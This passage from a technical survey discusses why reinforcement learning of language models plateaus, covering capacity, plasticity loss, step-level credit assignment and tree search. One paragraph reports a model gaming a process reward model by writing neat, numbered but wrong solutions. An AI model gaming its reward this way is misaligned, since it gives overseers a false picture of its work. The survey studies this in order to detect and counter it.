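The threshold is generous because a model only had to clearly beat chance for one of five branch counts. The GPT-5.4 result is probably a lower bound, since outsiders could not fine-tune that model.

Models trained directly on puzzles of length six, seven or eight did no better than chance. But models that had learned shorter puzzles, of length five at most, could solve some puzzles of up to length eight without further training, so they could carry out longer searches than they could learn from answers alone. Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write out its working, then gradually removed the working from its training. It then solved two-branch puzzles of length six perfectly in a single pass, so the network was large enough for puzzles twice as long as the longest it had learned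 from answers alone.

The training curves show that a model first learned to name any neighbour of the central node, which gets it to chance. It then either found the tracing strategy or memorised the training graphs. Models that could have carried out the strategy also memorised, so memorisation does not by itself show that a model is too weak.

Model size had more effect on how many branches a model could handle than on how long a puzzle it could solve. With ten branches, the small transformer couldn't learn to name a neighbour, while the 7-billion-parameter model solved ten-branch puzzles of length three perfectly. Giving the small transformer more layers, wider layers or more attention heads did not help it solve longer puzzles.

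When models learned from worked solutions and could write out their own working, they solved puzzles of length 20 after only 20 training updates. The solutions show the strategy, and the written tokens provide more computation. A team whose model fails without writing out its working should test the two changes separately, for example by first allowing more tokens without giving any solutions.

These experiments did not use reinforcement learning. Every training example included the correct answer, so the models had nothing to explore, and their failures at length six came from optimisation. A reward for the right final answer gives no more information than the answer itself, so reinforcement learning without written working would probably not have done better.

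### What the model learned in pretraining

Two networks of the same size can reach very different levels in reinforcement learning if one had better pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured this in chess, with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then trained on examples of written-out analysis, and finally trained on puzzles with GRPO. They received a reward only if every move in a puzzle's solution was right.

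Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute C added about the same amount to the score:

score = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and B is the gain in score per tenfold increase in compute. Models with lower pretraining loss, meaning better predictions of human moves, had a higher R_ref. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and R_ref was −0.93 at the smallest C_ref and −0.99 at the largest. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between B and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

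The team found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter model, taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. All of the checkpoints could represent the same policies, so network size can't explain the differences between them. A plateau that looks like a limit of the architecture may reflect what the model had not yet learned.

Better pretraining also raises the success rate at the start of reinforcement learning, which leaves fewer groups in which every attempt fails. The correlation therefore can't show whether knowledge helped directly or by improving exploration. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. This happened especially on hard puzzles, where reinforcement learning also reinforced wrong moves. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed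 nearly flat during reinforcement learning, and further pretraining often raised it more than reinforcement learning did.

Anyone with several pretrained checkpoints can check a stalled run against this relationship. If the run scores well below what its pretraining loss predicts, the training recipe is more likely to be the problem than missing knowledge. If it is on the trend, more pretraining is worth trying. The relationship describes runs that were still improving, so it predicts the score at a given amount of compute, not the score at which a run will stop improving.

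### Comparing models of different sizes

A size sweep trains models of several sizes with the same recipe and checks whether larger ones reach a higher plateau. A higher plateau suggests that capacity was the limit, but a larger model usually explores better too. It may also be easier to train under bootstrapping, as Fu and colleagues found. Berseth's deeper networks, however, left more of their good experience unused.

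Training models of different sizes on the same experience removes the difference in exploration. The team records the larger model's successful rollouts, trains both the larger and smaller models on them, and tests both on held-out problems. If the smaller model catches up, the larger model's earlier advantage came mainly from better exploration. If the smaller model still performs much worse, capacity becomes a more likely explanation, although optimisation could also explain the gap.

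The training settings also need tuning for each model size. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), the best learning rate for a 5-million-parameter model was three times the best rate for a 314-million-parameter one. A sweep that uses one learning rate for all sizes can favour either the smaller or the larger models.

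Short sweeps can also mislead. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms on small amounts of data does not reliably predict their ranking on large amounts. The ranking of model sizes can change with more data too, as it did in Craftax. A sweep in which size makes no difference does not rule out a capacity limit, because every model may be too small, or none may find anything to learn from.

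### Whether the network can still learn

A network that could once have learned the solution may have lost the ability during training. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the loss of plasticity by comparison with a new network:

plasticity loss = error of the trained network after learning a new task − error of a freshly initialised network after the same training

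The definition leads directly to a test, which is to train a copy of the stalled network and a new network on the same data and compare them. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that needs no second network. They add random offsets to the network's current outputs, train a copy to match the result for a fixed number of steps, and calculate

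plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

The offsets give a starting error of about 0.5 each time, which makes checkpoints comparable. If training cuts the error to 0.1 at an early checkpoint but only to 0.4 at a later one, plasticity has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2.

When the test was applied to agents controlling simulated robots with noisy sensors, most of those that never beat random behaviour on a four-legged running task had lost nearly all their plasticity. On an easier running task with a different robot, agents with more plasticity scored slightly lower on average. A low reading therefore doesn't show that lost plasticity caused the plateau, since an agent that has already learned a task may not need much plasticity.

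Language models lose plasticity too, though slowly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After each full rotation, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned. Every size eventually became slower to learn, and larger models held out longer. For a model with P parameters, the decline began after about

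1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. With the unrounded exponent, 0.8269, a 1-billion-parameter model would begin to decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 314 million parameters, but it agrees with earlier evidence that 1-billion-parameter models fine-tune less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. Three of the smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary. They may still make the problem worse, as *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less plasticity loss when the task changed gradually.

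An RLVR run of 1,000 steps, with 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens per step, processes about 2 billion tokens. If the same law applied, a run of that length would add little to the plasticity lost in pretraining. But nobody tested the law on reinforcement learning, whose updates are noisier and whose data change with the policy. A freshly initialised language model is also a poor comparison, because it has not been pretrained. A better comparison is to run the demonstration test on both the stalled checkpoint and the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. If the earlier checkpoint learns the solutions much faster, the stalled one has probably lost plasticity.

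### Dormant units and resets

Many researchers look for plasticity loss by counting dormant units, which are units that have nearly stopped responding. A unit's score is its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted a unit as dormant if its score was at most 0.01.

Measuring the share of dormant units takes little compute, but it does not reliably track the ability to learn. In those experiments, the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and it kept getting worse after the fifth rotation even though its share of dormant units did not rise. The average size of the weights was also unreliable. It fell for a long period in the 106-million-parameter model while learning got worse. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant units cause the problem or are only a symptom. *PRIME* (2026) adds that activation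 alone can't distinguish useless units from units with low activation that still receive strong gradients and may be about to learn something.

Resets test the cause more directly. The team gives some or all of the network new random weights, keeps the stored experience and continues training. If the score then rises above the old plateau, the experience was good enough and something about the old weights was limiting the agent. Bordne and Biedenkapp reset their agents every 200,000 steps, which helped on the two harder tasks but not on the easy one. But in the noisiest runs of the four-legged task, the value estimates of agents without resets had also diverged. A reset both clears such estimates and restores plasticity, so an improvement doesn't show which of these helped.

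Resetting a policy also changes how the agent behaves, and therefore what it explores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) avoids this by leaving the network's outputs unchanged at first. It freezes the network's last layers, called the head, then adds a new trainable head and subtracts a frozen copy of it:

output = old head + new head − frozen copy of new head

The two new terms cancel until training changes one of them, so the agent at first behaves as before but has fresh weights to learn with. In Atari, scores improved a lot in some games and hardly changed in others. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the method separately to the policy network and to the critic, the network that estimates returns, in two simulated robot tasks. It concluded that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main problem.

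Sometimes the network can still learn but receives too weak a signal from new experience. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, point out that after k episodes the newest one makes up only 1/k of the replay buffer (the store of past experience), or 0.1% after 1,000 episodes. They sampled recent experience more often, which improved several algorithms without any change to the network. At least part of those agents' shortfall was therefore an optimisation failure.

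### Lost plasticity or lost exploration

A shortage of exploration can look like a loss of plasticity. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) studies PPO agents that control robots. These agents choose each action by adding random noise to their preferred action, and the typical size of the noise, σ, usually shrinks during training. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the average gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpness of the loss (how abruptly its slope changes) at least in proportion to 1/σ². When σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become roughly ten times larger and sharpness a hundred times greater, so a previously safe step size may ruin the policy.

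They tested this on a standard plasticity benchmark, where a simulated four-legged robot has to adapt whenever the friction of the ground changes and ordinary PPO eventually collapses. The two remedies that prevented the collapse, one of which regularly replaces little-used units, also kept σ from shrinking as far. When the team forced σ in ordinary PPO to follow the values recorded under the simpler remedy, PPO did about as well as it did with that remedy. Reducing the step size as σ shrank, without restoring the noise, also prevented the collapse, but the reward reached little more than 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods.

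The same thing happened with a robot arm that had to relearn a reaching task after the researchers locked one of its joints. Setting σ back to its initial value let the trained network solve the new task within 100 iterations, and the advantage carried over to a real arm. The results cover only PPO with this type of noise, but the check takes little compute. If restoring the noise ends the plateau without resetting the weights, the network had not lost its ability to learn.

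## Testing whether credit assignment is the problem

If the model can learn the solution from demonstrations, and the training record contains at least a few good attempts or parts of attempts, a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the plateau. More exploration may not help much either, because the agent may already be taking some of the right steps while training fails to distinguish them from the rest.

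### One reward for many decisions

Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which works reasonably well for short answers. Rollouts from agents that use tools are much longer. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, these rollouts run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins the attempt, GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later actions as heavily as the mistake.

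Extending the earlier toy case, in which only one of 100 choices mattered, shows how the signal weakens. Suppose the agent makes T two-way choices at random, and one of them is decisive. In a batch of n rollouts, half succeed and get an advantage of +1, and the other half get −1. At the decisive choice, every rollout pushes the policy in the right direction. At a neutral choice, each rollout pushes in a random direction, and after averaging, the typical leftover push is 1/√n as large as the decisive one. The T − 1 neutral choices together produce √(T − 1) times as much noise as one of them, so

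signal / noise = √(n / (T − 1))

With eight rollouts, the ratio is 0.94 for 10 choices, 0.28 for 100 and 0.09 for 1,000. Keeping it at 1 requires about as many rollouts as there are neutral choices. Perfect step-level credit would remove the noise by giving the neutral choices an advantage of zero.

### The credit-swap test

The most direct test keeps the data and the model fixed and changes only the credit:

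1. Make two copies of the stalled checkpoint, and give both the same recent rollouts, learning rate and number of updates.
2. Train one copy with the usual whole-rollout credit and the other with step-level credit.
3. Scale the step-level advantages to the same average size as the usual ones. Otherwise the second copy may learn faster only because its updates are larger.
4. Compare the two copies on new attempts at the stalled tasks.

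If only the copy with step-level credit improves, credit assignment was probably limiting the run. If neither improves, the step-level credit may be wrong, the rollouts may contain nothing worth reinforcing, or an optimisation failure may affect both copies. The test has to be short because the rollouts become less relevant as the copies move away from the policy that produced them. Letting each copy collect new rollouts allows a longer test, but the copies will then also differ in how they explore.

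The test needs step-level credit, and the most reliable way to estimate it is to return to a saved state and try a different action. Suppose an agent opens a file at turn 12 of a coding task. The team restores the environment to its state just before that turn, then runs 20 continuations in which the agent opens the file and 20 in which it does something else. If 12 of the first 20 succeed and 4 of the second 20 do, opening the file raises the chance of success by about 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. *From Reasoning to Agentic* shows that this kind of estimate is unbiased if both sets start from the same state and continue under the same conditions.

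Feeding the conversation back to the model does not restore the environment, which may contain things the conversation doesn't show. The survey describes a case where nobody could tell from the text, actions and rewards alone whether an action helped or hurt. Restoring states also takes a lot of compute. Running 40 continuations from every step of eight 50-step rollouts would require 16,000 partial rollouts, so most methods use a substitute that needs less compute.

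### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid the extra rollouts by looking for states that already occur more than once. Their method, GiGPO, starts several rollouts of the same task from the same state, as GRPO does. It then finds every point at which the agent was in an identical situation, such as the same page of a website, and compares what happened after each action there. The final advantage of an action is

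A = A(rollout) + ω × A(step)

where the first term is the usual GRPO advantage, the second compares actions taken from the same state, and ω sets the weight of the second term.

One of their examples comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the first rollout, the agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In the second, it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. The agent therefore sees the results page three times and takes a different action each time. If each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 5%, clicking the wrong item has a return of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, clicking the right item 0.95 and clicking "next page" 0. Subtracting the average of 0.60 gives step advantages of about +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60.

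The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. GiGPO measures how soon success followed an action, which is only a rough guide to whether the action helped.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on WebShop and on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 72.8% under GRPO to 86.7% under GiGPO on ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to 65.0% on WebShop. The step-level comparison added about half a second to training iterations of about six minutes. When the team removed the step-level term, success fell, especially on the harder tasks.

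That experiment comes close to the credit-swap test because only the credit formula changed. But each version collected its own rollouts from the start of training, so the result shows that step-level credit helped overall, not that poor credit had caused a plateau. *State2State* (2026) uses GiGPO to run a related check of whether an extra training stage before reinforcement learning still helps once the agent has finer credit.

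GiGPO depends on repeated states. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states occurred more than once, but exact repeats may be hard to find in more complex environments. If no state repeats, GiGPO is the same as GRPO.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

Step-level comparison based on final rewards has a more serious limit. If every rollout in a group fails, every action in it has a return of zero, so GiGPO finds no differences between them.

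Such groups are common. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All eight failed on 45.6% of prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of prompts in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass of GRPO through the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model's shares on DAPO-MATH were only slightly lower, at 79.2% before training and 77.5% after.

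*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a method that can learn from these groups. After each rollout, the model reviews its attempt and lists its errors. Each entry must name a type of error from a fixed list, the step where it occurred and an exact quotation from that step, which a program checks. The method then estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and divides a penalty among the steps with errors in proportion to those errors' harm scores. For example, if a failed rollout has a penalty of 3 and two steps contain errors with harm scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the first loses 2 points, the second loses 1 and the other steps lose nothing.

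The team compared FAULT with GRPO and GiGPO on ALFWorld, starting all three from the same checkpoint:

| Method | All-fail groups used | All-success groups used | Share of all groups used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| GiGPO | 0% | about 75% | 72% |
| FAULT | 100% | 90% | 95% |

GiGPO can use more groups than GRPO, but in all of the extra groups every attempt succeeded, so it can only teach the agent to finish sooner there. On a plateau made up of failures, it has no more usable groups than GRPO.

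Zhu and colleagues count a group as "used" if the gap between its highest and lowest credit is more than 5% of the method's average gap in groups with mixed results. This criterion is also weak because it shows only that the method treats parts of the group differently, not that it treats them correctly. Random penalties could produce very high coverage.

The team therefore checked where the penalties fell. A separate language model marked the decisive error in each of 300 failed rollouts, meaning the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. The team then ranked the steps from largest penalty to smallest and scored each method by the average of 1/rank for the marked step, allowing an error of one step. A method that always ranked the decisive error first would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and random ranking 0.266. FAULT's largest penalty fell on exactly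 the marked step in 82 rollouts, compared with 21 for GiGPO.

FAULT is clearly better at this, but it still missed the exact step in nearly three-quarters of the rollouts. The marked steps also came from a single model, and nobody tested them by correcting those steps and continuing the attempts to see whether they would have succeeded.

### Missing success or missing credit

An all-fail group can come from either an exploration problem or a credit problem, depending on what the failed attempts contain. Suppose eight attempts at the 20-press lock all fail. One may have begun with five correct presses, but if nothing in the record shows this, even a perfect learner could not tell it from the others. In that case, finer credit assignment cannot help, and the agent needs to explore more.

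Now suppose the lock clicks after each correct press and the agent's record includes the clicks. The same eight attempts then contain enough information to tell which presses were right. If the learner uses only the final reward, the plateau is now a credit assignment problem. In the earlier breakdown, part of the shortfall moves from the exploration gap to the learning gap, even though the agent has pressed the same buttons.

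In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of partial progress in ALFWorld and WebShop. Early in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% of rollouts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no successful rollout. Yet human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts carried a useful signal.

The 72.2% is best read as an upper limit on partial progress, because Zhang and colleagues counted an action as useful if it revealed relevant information, completed part of the task or was a valid command that the environment carried out. An agent that walked back and forth between two rooms would get a perfect score by the last criterion. A valid command shows that the agent can operate the environment, which matters early in training, but it may not bring the agent closer to the goal.

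Their training method, TRCA, uses a stricter standard. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no checks for each environment, and ordinary code applies them to every step. An agent looking for an apple earns credit when it first sees the apple and again when it picks it up. It loses credit for a command the environment rejects, and a valid command earns nothing by itself. Most of the weight goes to conditions the agent meets for the first time, so it can't earn much by looking at the apple repeatedly. Two failed rollouts can therefore get different credit if only one found the apple.

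With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRCA reached 92.0% success on ALFWorld, compared with 77.9% for GRPO and 86.7% for GiGPO. The comparison with GiGPO is less reliable because the GiGPO figures are identical to those Feng and colleagues published, while the GRPO figures are new and much higher than theirs. On WebShop, for example, GRPO scored 71.4% in the new experiments and 56.8% in the old ones. Part of TRCA's lead over GiGPO may therefore come from a better training setup.

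A team can look for partial progress in its own run by listing the stages of a task and counting how many failed rollouts reach each one. If some rollouts get much further than others, the team can restore the furthest states and let the agent continue from there. If the agent succeeds more often from these states than from the beginning, the progress is real, and finer credit assignment can reinforce the actions that led to it. If every attempt fails at the first stage, better credit assignment for later stages won't help.

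### Scoring steps with another model

Mathematics problems usually have no rooms or apples to check for. The common substitute is a process reward model, a second model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses one only when all eight responses to a prompt fail, and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. It first adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, so three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have totals of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. It then compares each total with the average for the prompt.

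Adding later scores to a step's own gives the step credit for what it leads to, but it also favours early steps. Three steps that each score 0.9 would have totals of 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, so the last would look worst only because nothing follows it.

Process reward models are also easy to game. When the team replaced the verifier with the product of the step scores, the process reward rose quickly but correctness hardly changed. The model learned to write long, neatly numbered solutions that contained basic errors. After training on the full MATH set with this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% on MATH-500, a standard test set, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO.

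Scoring responses with a second process reward model helps reveal gaming. The model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the reward model used in training but only 0.03 under a different one. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14 under the same two. VeriGate blocks one form of gaming, because its advantages don't change if a habit adds the same amount to every step's total across the responses to a prompt. A habit that raises every step's own score would usually still change the advantages, because the totals of early steps include more scores. A habit that appears in only some of the responses can also still earn extra credit.

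The scores were also least reliable on hard problems, where VeriGate depends on them most. They matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions to the harder DAPO-MATH problems got low scores. On a set of the hardest training prompts, the share of correct answers stayed close to zero with every method, including VeriGate.

### What an improvement from step rewards shows

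If a run starts improving after a team adds step rewards, poor credit assignment is only one possible explanation for the earlier plateau. The rewards may also contain information that the agent never had. A process reward model is trained on labelled solutions, TRCA's checks reveal which objects and actions matter, and FAULT first trains the model on error reports from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

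Zhu and colleagues ran controls that show how large this effect can be. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run per row:

| Method | Trained on error reports first | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GRPO | yes | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | yes | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | yes | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

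On ALFWorld, training on the error reports raised GRPO's success rate by 22 points without any change in how it assigned credit. FAULT, starting from the same checkpoint, scored 19 points higher still. Comparing FAULT only with ordinary GRPO would have made all 42 points look like the effect of better credit assignment. FAULT's lead over GiGPO was also smaller where rollouts were shorter. It led by 10.4 points on ALFWorld (up to 30 steps) and 5.0 on WebShop (up to 15), but was 2.7 points behind on the search questions (up to four). This would fit with finer credit assignment mattering more in longer rollouts, although FAULT also trained on a different reward in WebShop.

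VeriGate's experiments more directly separate the effect of using a reward model's judgement from the effect of assigning credit to individual steps. Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on 2,969 MATH problems for which every sampled response had earned zero reward after one pass of GRPO. The average score on six mathematics tests was 14.9% with GRPO, 23.4% when the process reward model gave each whole response a single score, and 24.7% with VeriGate's step-level credit. Most of the improvement came from adding the reward model's judgement, and only 1.3 points came with the change to step-level credit.

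Step rewards can also change what the agent explores. Suppose a task has three stages, and the agent completes each one 10% of the time once it reaches it. It completes the whole task in 0.1% of rollouts, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success. If step rewards raise the first two rates to 90%, the agent succeeds in 8.1% of rollouts, and about half of the groups contain a success. Ordinary GRPO could then learn the last stage. Here, step rewards improve credit assignment for the first two stages, but they help with the last stage by letting the agent attempt it more often.

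The credit-swap test can separate these effects if the team adds a third copy of the model. This copy gets the same total credit for each rollout as the step-level copy, but spread evenly over the steps. If it improves as much as the step-level copy, the benefit came from the new information and not from how the credit was divided among the steps. All three copies train on the same saved rollouts, so differences in exploration can't explain the result.

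## Using search, hints and easier tasks to break the plateau

When nearly every attempt fails at the first stage of a task, finer credit assignment has nothing to work with, and the good behaviour has to come from somewhere else. A team can search for solutions, give the model a hint or start it on an easier version of the task. These are remedies for poor exploration, but they also test for it, because the team can see what the model does with good behaviour once it has some:

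- If search finds a solution and the policy learns to produce it without help, exploration was limiting the run.
- If search finds a solution and the policy can't learn it, optimisation or capacity is the more likely cause.
- If search finds nothing, the question stays open.

The toy cases show all three outcomes. Search quickly finds every right answer for the linear XOR agent, but the agent still stays at 75%. The agent facing the 20-press lock can learn the sequence as soon as a search finds it. But even a search that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 tries on average, half as many as random pressing, and it has less than a 1% chance of opening the lock if it stops after 10,000.

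### Expert iteration

The simplest way to turn search into training is expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, using the board game Hex. The current policy combined with a search serves as the expert:

1. Freeze the policy and spend extra computation on each problem, either with a tree search or by sampling many attempts.
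2. Keep the best behaviour, as judged by a checker or the result of the game.
3. Train the policy to imitate it.
4. Repeat, with the improved policy guiding the next search.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. A search of 300 attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one success. If training on the successes raises the rate to 5%, the next round needs only 59 attempts for the same chance, so the team can use the remaining attempts on harder problems.

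Each round produces two scores for the training problems, one for the policy with search and one for the policy alone. If the policy alone improves on problems that only search could solve before, it is learning the solutions that search finds. If search keeps solving them but the policy alone doesn't improve, more search won't help. This evidence is cleaner than most in this section because the model generates the solutions and the only outside information is the checker's verdict.

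### Monte Carlo tree search

Sampling whole attempts wastes effort when many of them go wrong in the same place. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores attempts as a tree, in which each node is a state and each branch an action, and decides where to look next from the results so far. It repeats four stages, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, describe as follows:

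1. Selection: start at the root and follow the most promising branches.
2. Expansion: add a branch that the search has not tried.
3. Simulation: estimate how well that branch turns out, for example by playing on to the end.
4. Backpropagation: update the averages and visit counts along the path.

The standard selection rule, called UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

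where Q is the average result of the action, n is the number of visits to its branch, N is the number of visits to the parent state and c sets the weight on exploration. (Implementations also add a tiny constant to n.)

Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited a state 100 times. Action A has an average result of 0.6 after 90 visits, and action B has 0.4 after 10. A scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and B scores 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the search tries B again, although B's average is lower. If B's average falls to 0.3 after 30 total visits, its score drops to 0.70 and the search returns to A.

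AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program trained without human games, combined this search with expert iteration. Its selection rule multiplied the exploration term by the network's probability for each move, so the search started with the moves that the network rated most likely. The network then trained to match each move's share of the search's visits. If the search visited two moves 90 and 10 times, the targets were 90% and 10%, even if the network had started at 50% each. A second output learned to predict the winner.

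*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero with search and 3,055 for its network alone. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The network alone played nearly as well as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144. Training had therefore moved a lot of what search discovers into the network. The remaining gap of more than 2,000 points doesn't show that the network had too few weights, because a network that picks its move in one pass has little chance to work through the opponent's replies.

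### Returning to promising states

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, used a simpler search for Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that explores by adding noise to its actions often reaches a promising place once and then can't get back to it. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the distinct situations it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores from there with random actions. It updates the archive when it reaches a new situation or reaches a known one with a higher score.

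This phase produces only fixed sequences of button presses, so a second phase trains a policy from them. Training starts near the end of a successful run, and the starting point moves back as the policy improves. Without hand-coded knowledge of the game, the resulting policies averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record.

Go-Explore's search found good behaviour and a policy learned it, so exploration was clearly part of the problem. But its second phase also changed how the policy learned. Berseth's agents produced good rollouts in the same game and failed to learn from them, so some of Go-Explore's success may have come from a better learning method.

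### Tree search inside language-model training

Go suits tree search well because a program can determine who won, return easily to any position and list every legal move. Search in other tasks also needs a way to check results, states it can revisit and a sensible way to branch. Mathematics problems meet the first two conditions, because a program can check the answer and the state is just the text so far. To return to an earlier state, an agent that uses tools also has to restore its files and web pages. Branching is hard for all language models, since almost any token can come next and many different continuations express the same idea.

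Early attempts at search were discouraging. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) guided MCTS with a value model, a network that estimates how promising each partial answer is. Search could improve answers at test time, but it was hard to train a good enough value model and to keep improving the policy through its own searches. Search was also expensive. In an example from *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a single tree for one mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens, which cost about $100.

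Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, tried tree search on a model that had already reached a plateau. They started from the second version of ProRL, with 1.5 billion parameters, whose scores were barely rising after 3,000 training steps. To save compute, they searched only on problems that the model failed in all four trial attempts, and they stored each correct solution for reuse. Their search compares all the unfinished branches in the tree at once and extends the best one, instead of starting again from the root each time. The comparison with longer ordinary training, averaged over six mathematics tests, was:

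| Further training | Steps | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for drifting | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for drifting | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| With tree search | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

At equal compute, tree search gained about 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from poor exploration, but their other experiments make that doubtful. Their first version of tree search scored 60.27%, below the model they started from. Changes to how they assigned and scaled credit raised the score to 62.32%, and a better way of choosing branches added only another 0.63 points.

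The choice of wrong answers to train on also mattered. When a search finds no correct answer, DeepSearch trains the model against the wrong answer in which it was most confident. When the wrong answer was chosen at random instead, the score was 62.09%, about the same as with longer ordinary training. DeepSearch did get past the plateau, but mostly for reasons other than finding new solutions.

### Branching where the model is unsure

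In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that standard MCTS solved fewer problems than independent sampling with the same compute. Their alternative generates six complete responses, finds the two tokens in each where the model was most uncertain, and generates two new continuations from each of those points. This gives 6 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 30 responses. Because many of them share their openings, generating them takes about as much compute as generating 16 independent ones.

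The tree search solved modestly more problems than independent sampling, using roughly the same number of tokens. On 500 olympiad-level problems, it found at least one correct answer to 56.9%, compared with 52.4% for 16 independent responses, although it used 12% more tokens. Branching at random tokens reached 54.8%. With a larger budget, the tree solved 71.0%, compared with 67.4% for 64 independent responses, and used slightly fewer tokens.

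A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% on six tests when trained with trees and 41.6% when trained with independent responses. But the tree version trained on 30 responses per problem and the independent version on 16. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 responses from each tree, the average fell by 3.2 points, more than the original 2.9-point lead. The tree was therefore useful mainly as a way to get extra training data with little computation. Generating responses with trees also took about twice as long, because current software handles branching poorly.

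Zhang and colleagues attribute part of MCTS's weakness to counting visits separately for branches that use the same method in different words. In one of their examples, the search had made eight visits to a branch that solves a problem by substitution. It had visited two other branches once each, one with the same substitution reworded and one with a different method. UCT gives those two branches the same exploration bonus, so it uses attempts on a method it has already explored. In a simplified model where every inferior method has m equivalent wordings, separate counts multiply the long-run number of attempts on inferior methods by m.

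LPC-MCTS estimates how often the search has visited similar states. On each visit to a state, it generates a new list of random +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict that list from the model's internal representation of the state. The best prediction for a state visited n times is the average of its n lists, and the expected square of each entry in that average is 1/n. A state visited four times gives about 0.25, and a new one gives about 1. Because the network makes similar predictions for similar states, a familiar method in new words gets a higher count and a smaller bonus than a new method would.

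The averages on five mathematics competitions, with and without search at test time, were:

| Model | Training | Policy alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| | Standard MCTS | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| | LPC-MCTS | 24.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| | Standard MCTS | 53.3% | 62.1% |
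| | LPC-MCTS | 54.0% | 66.5% |

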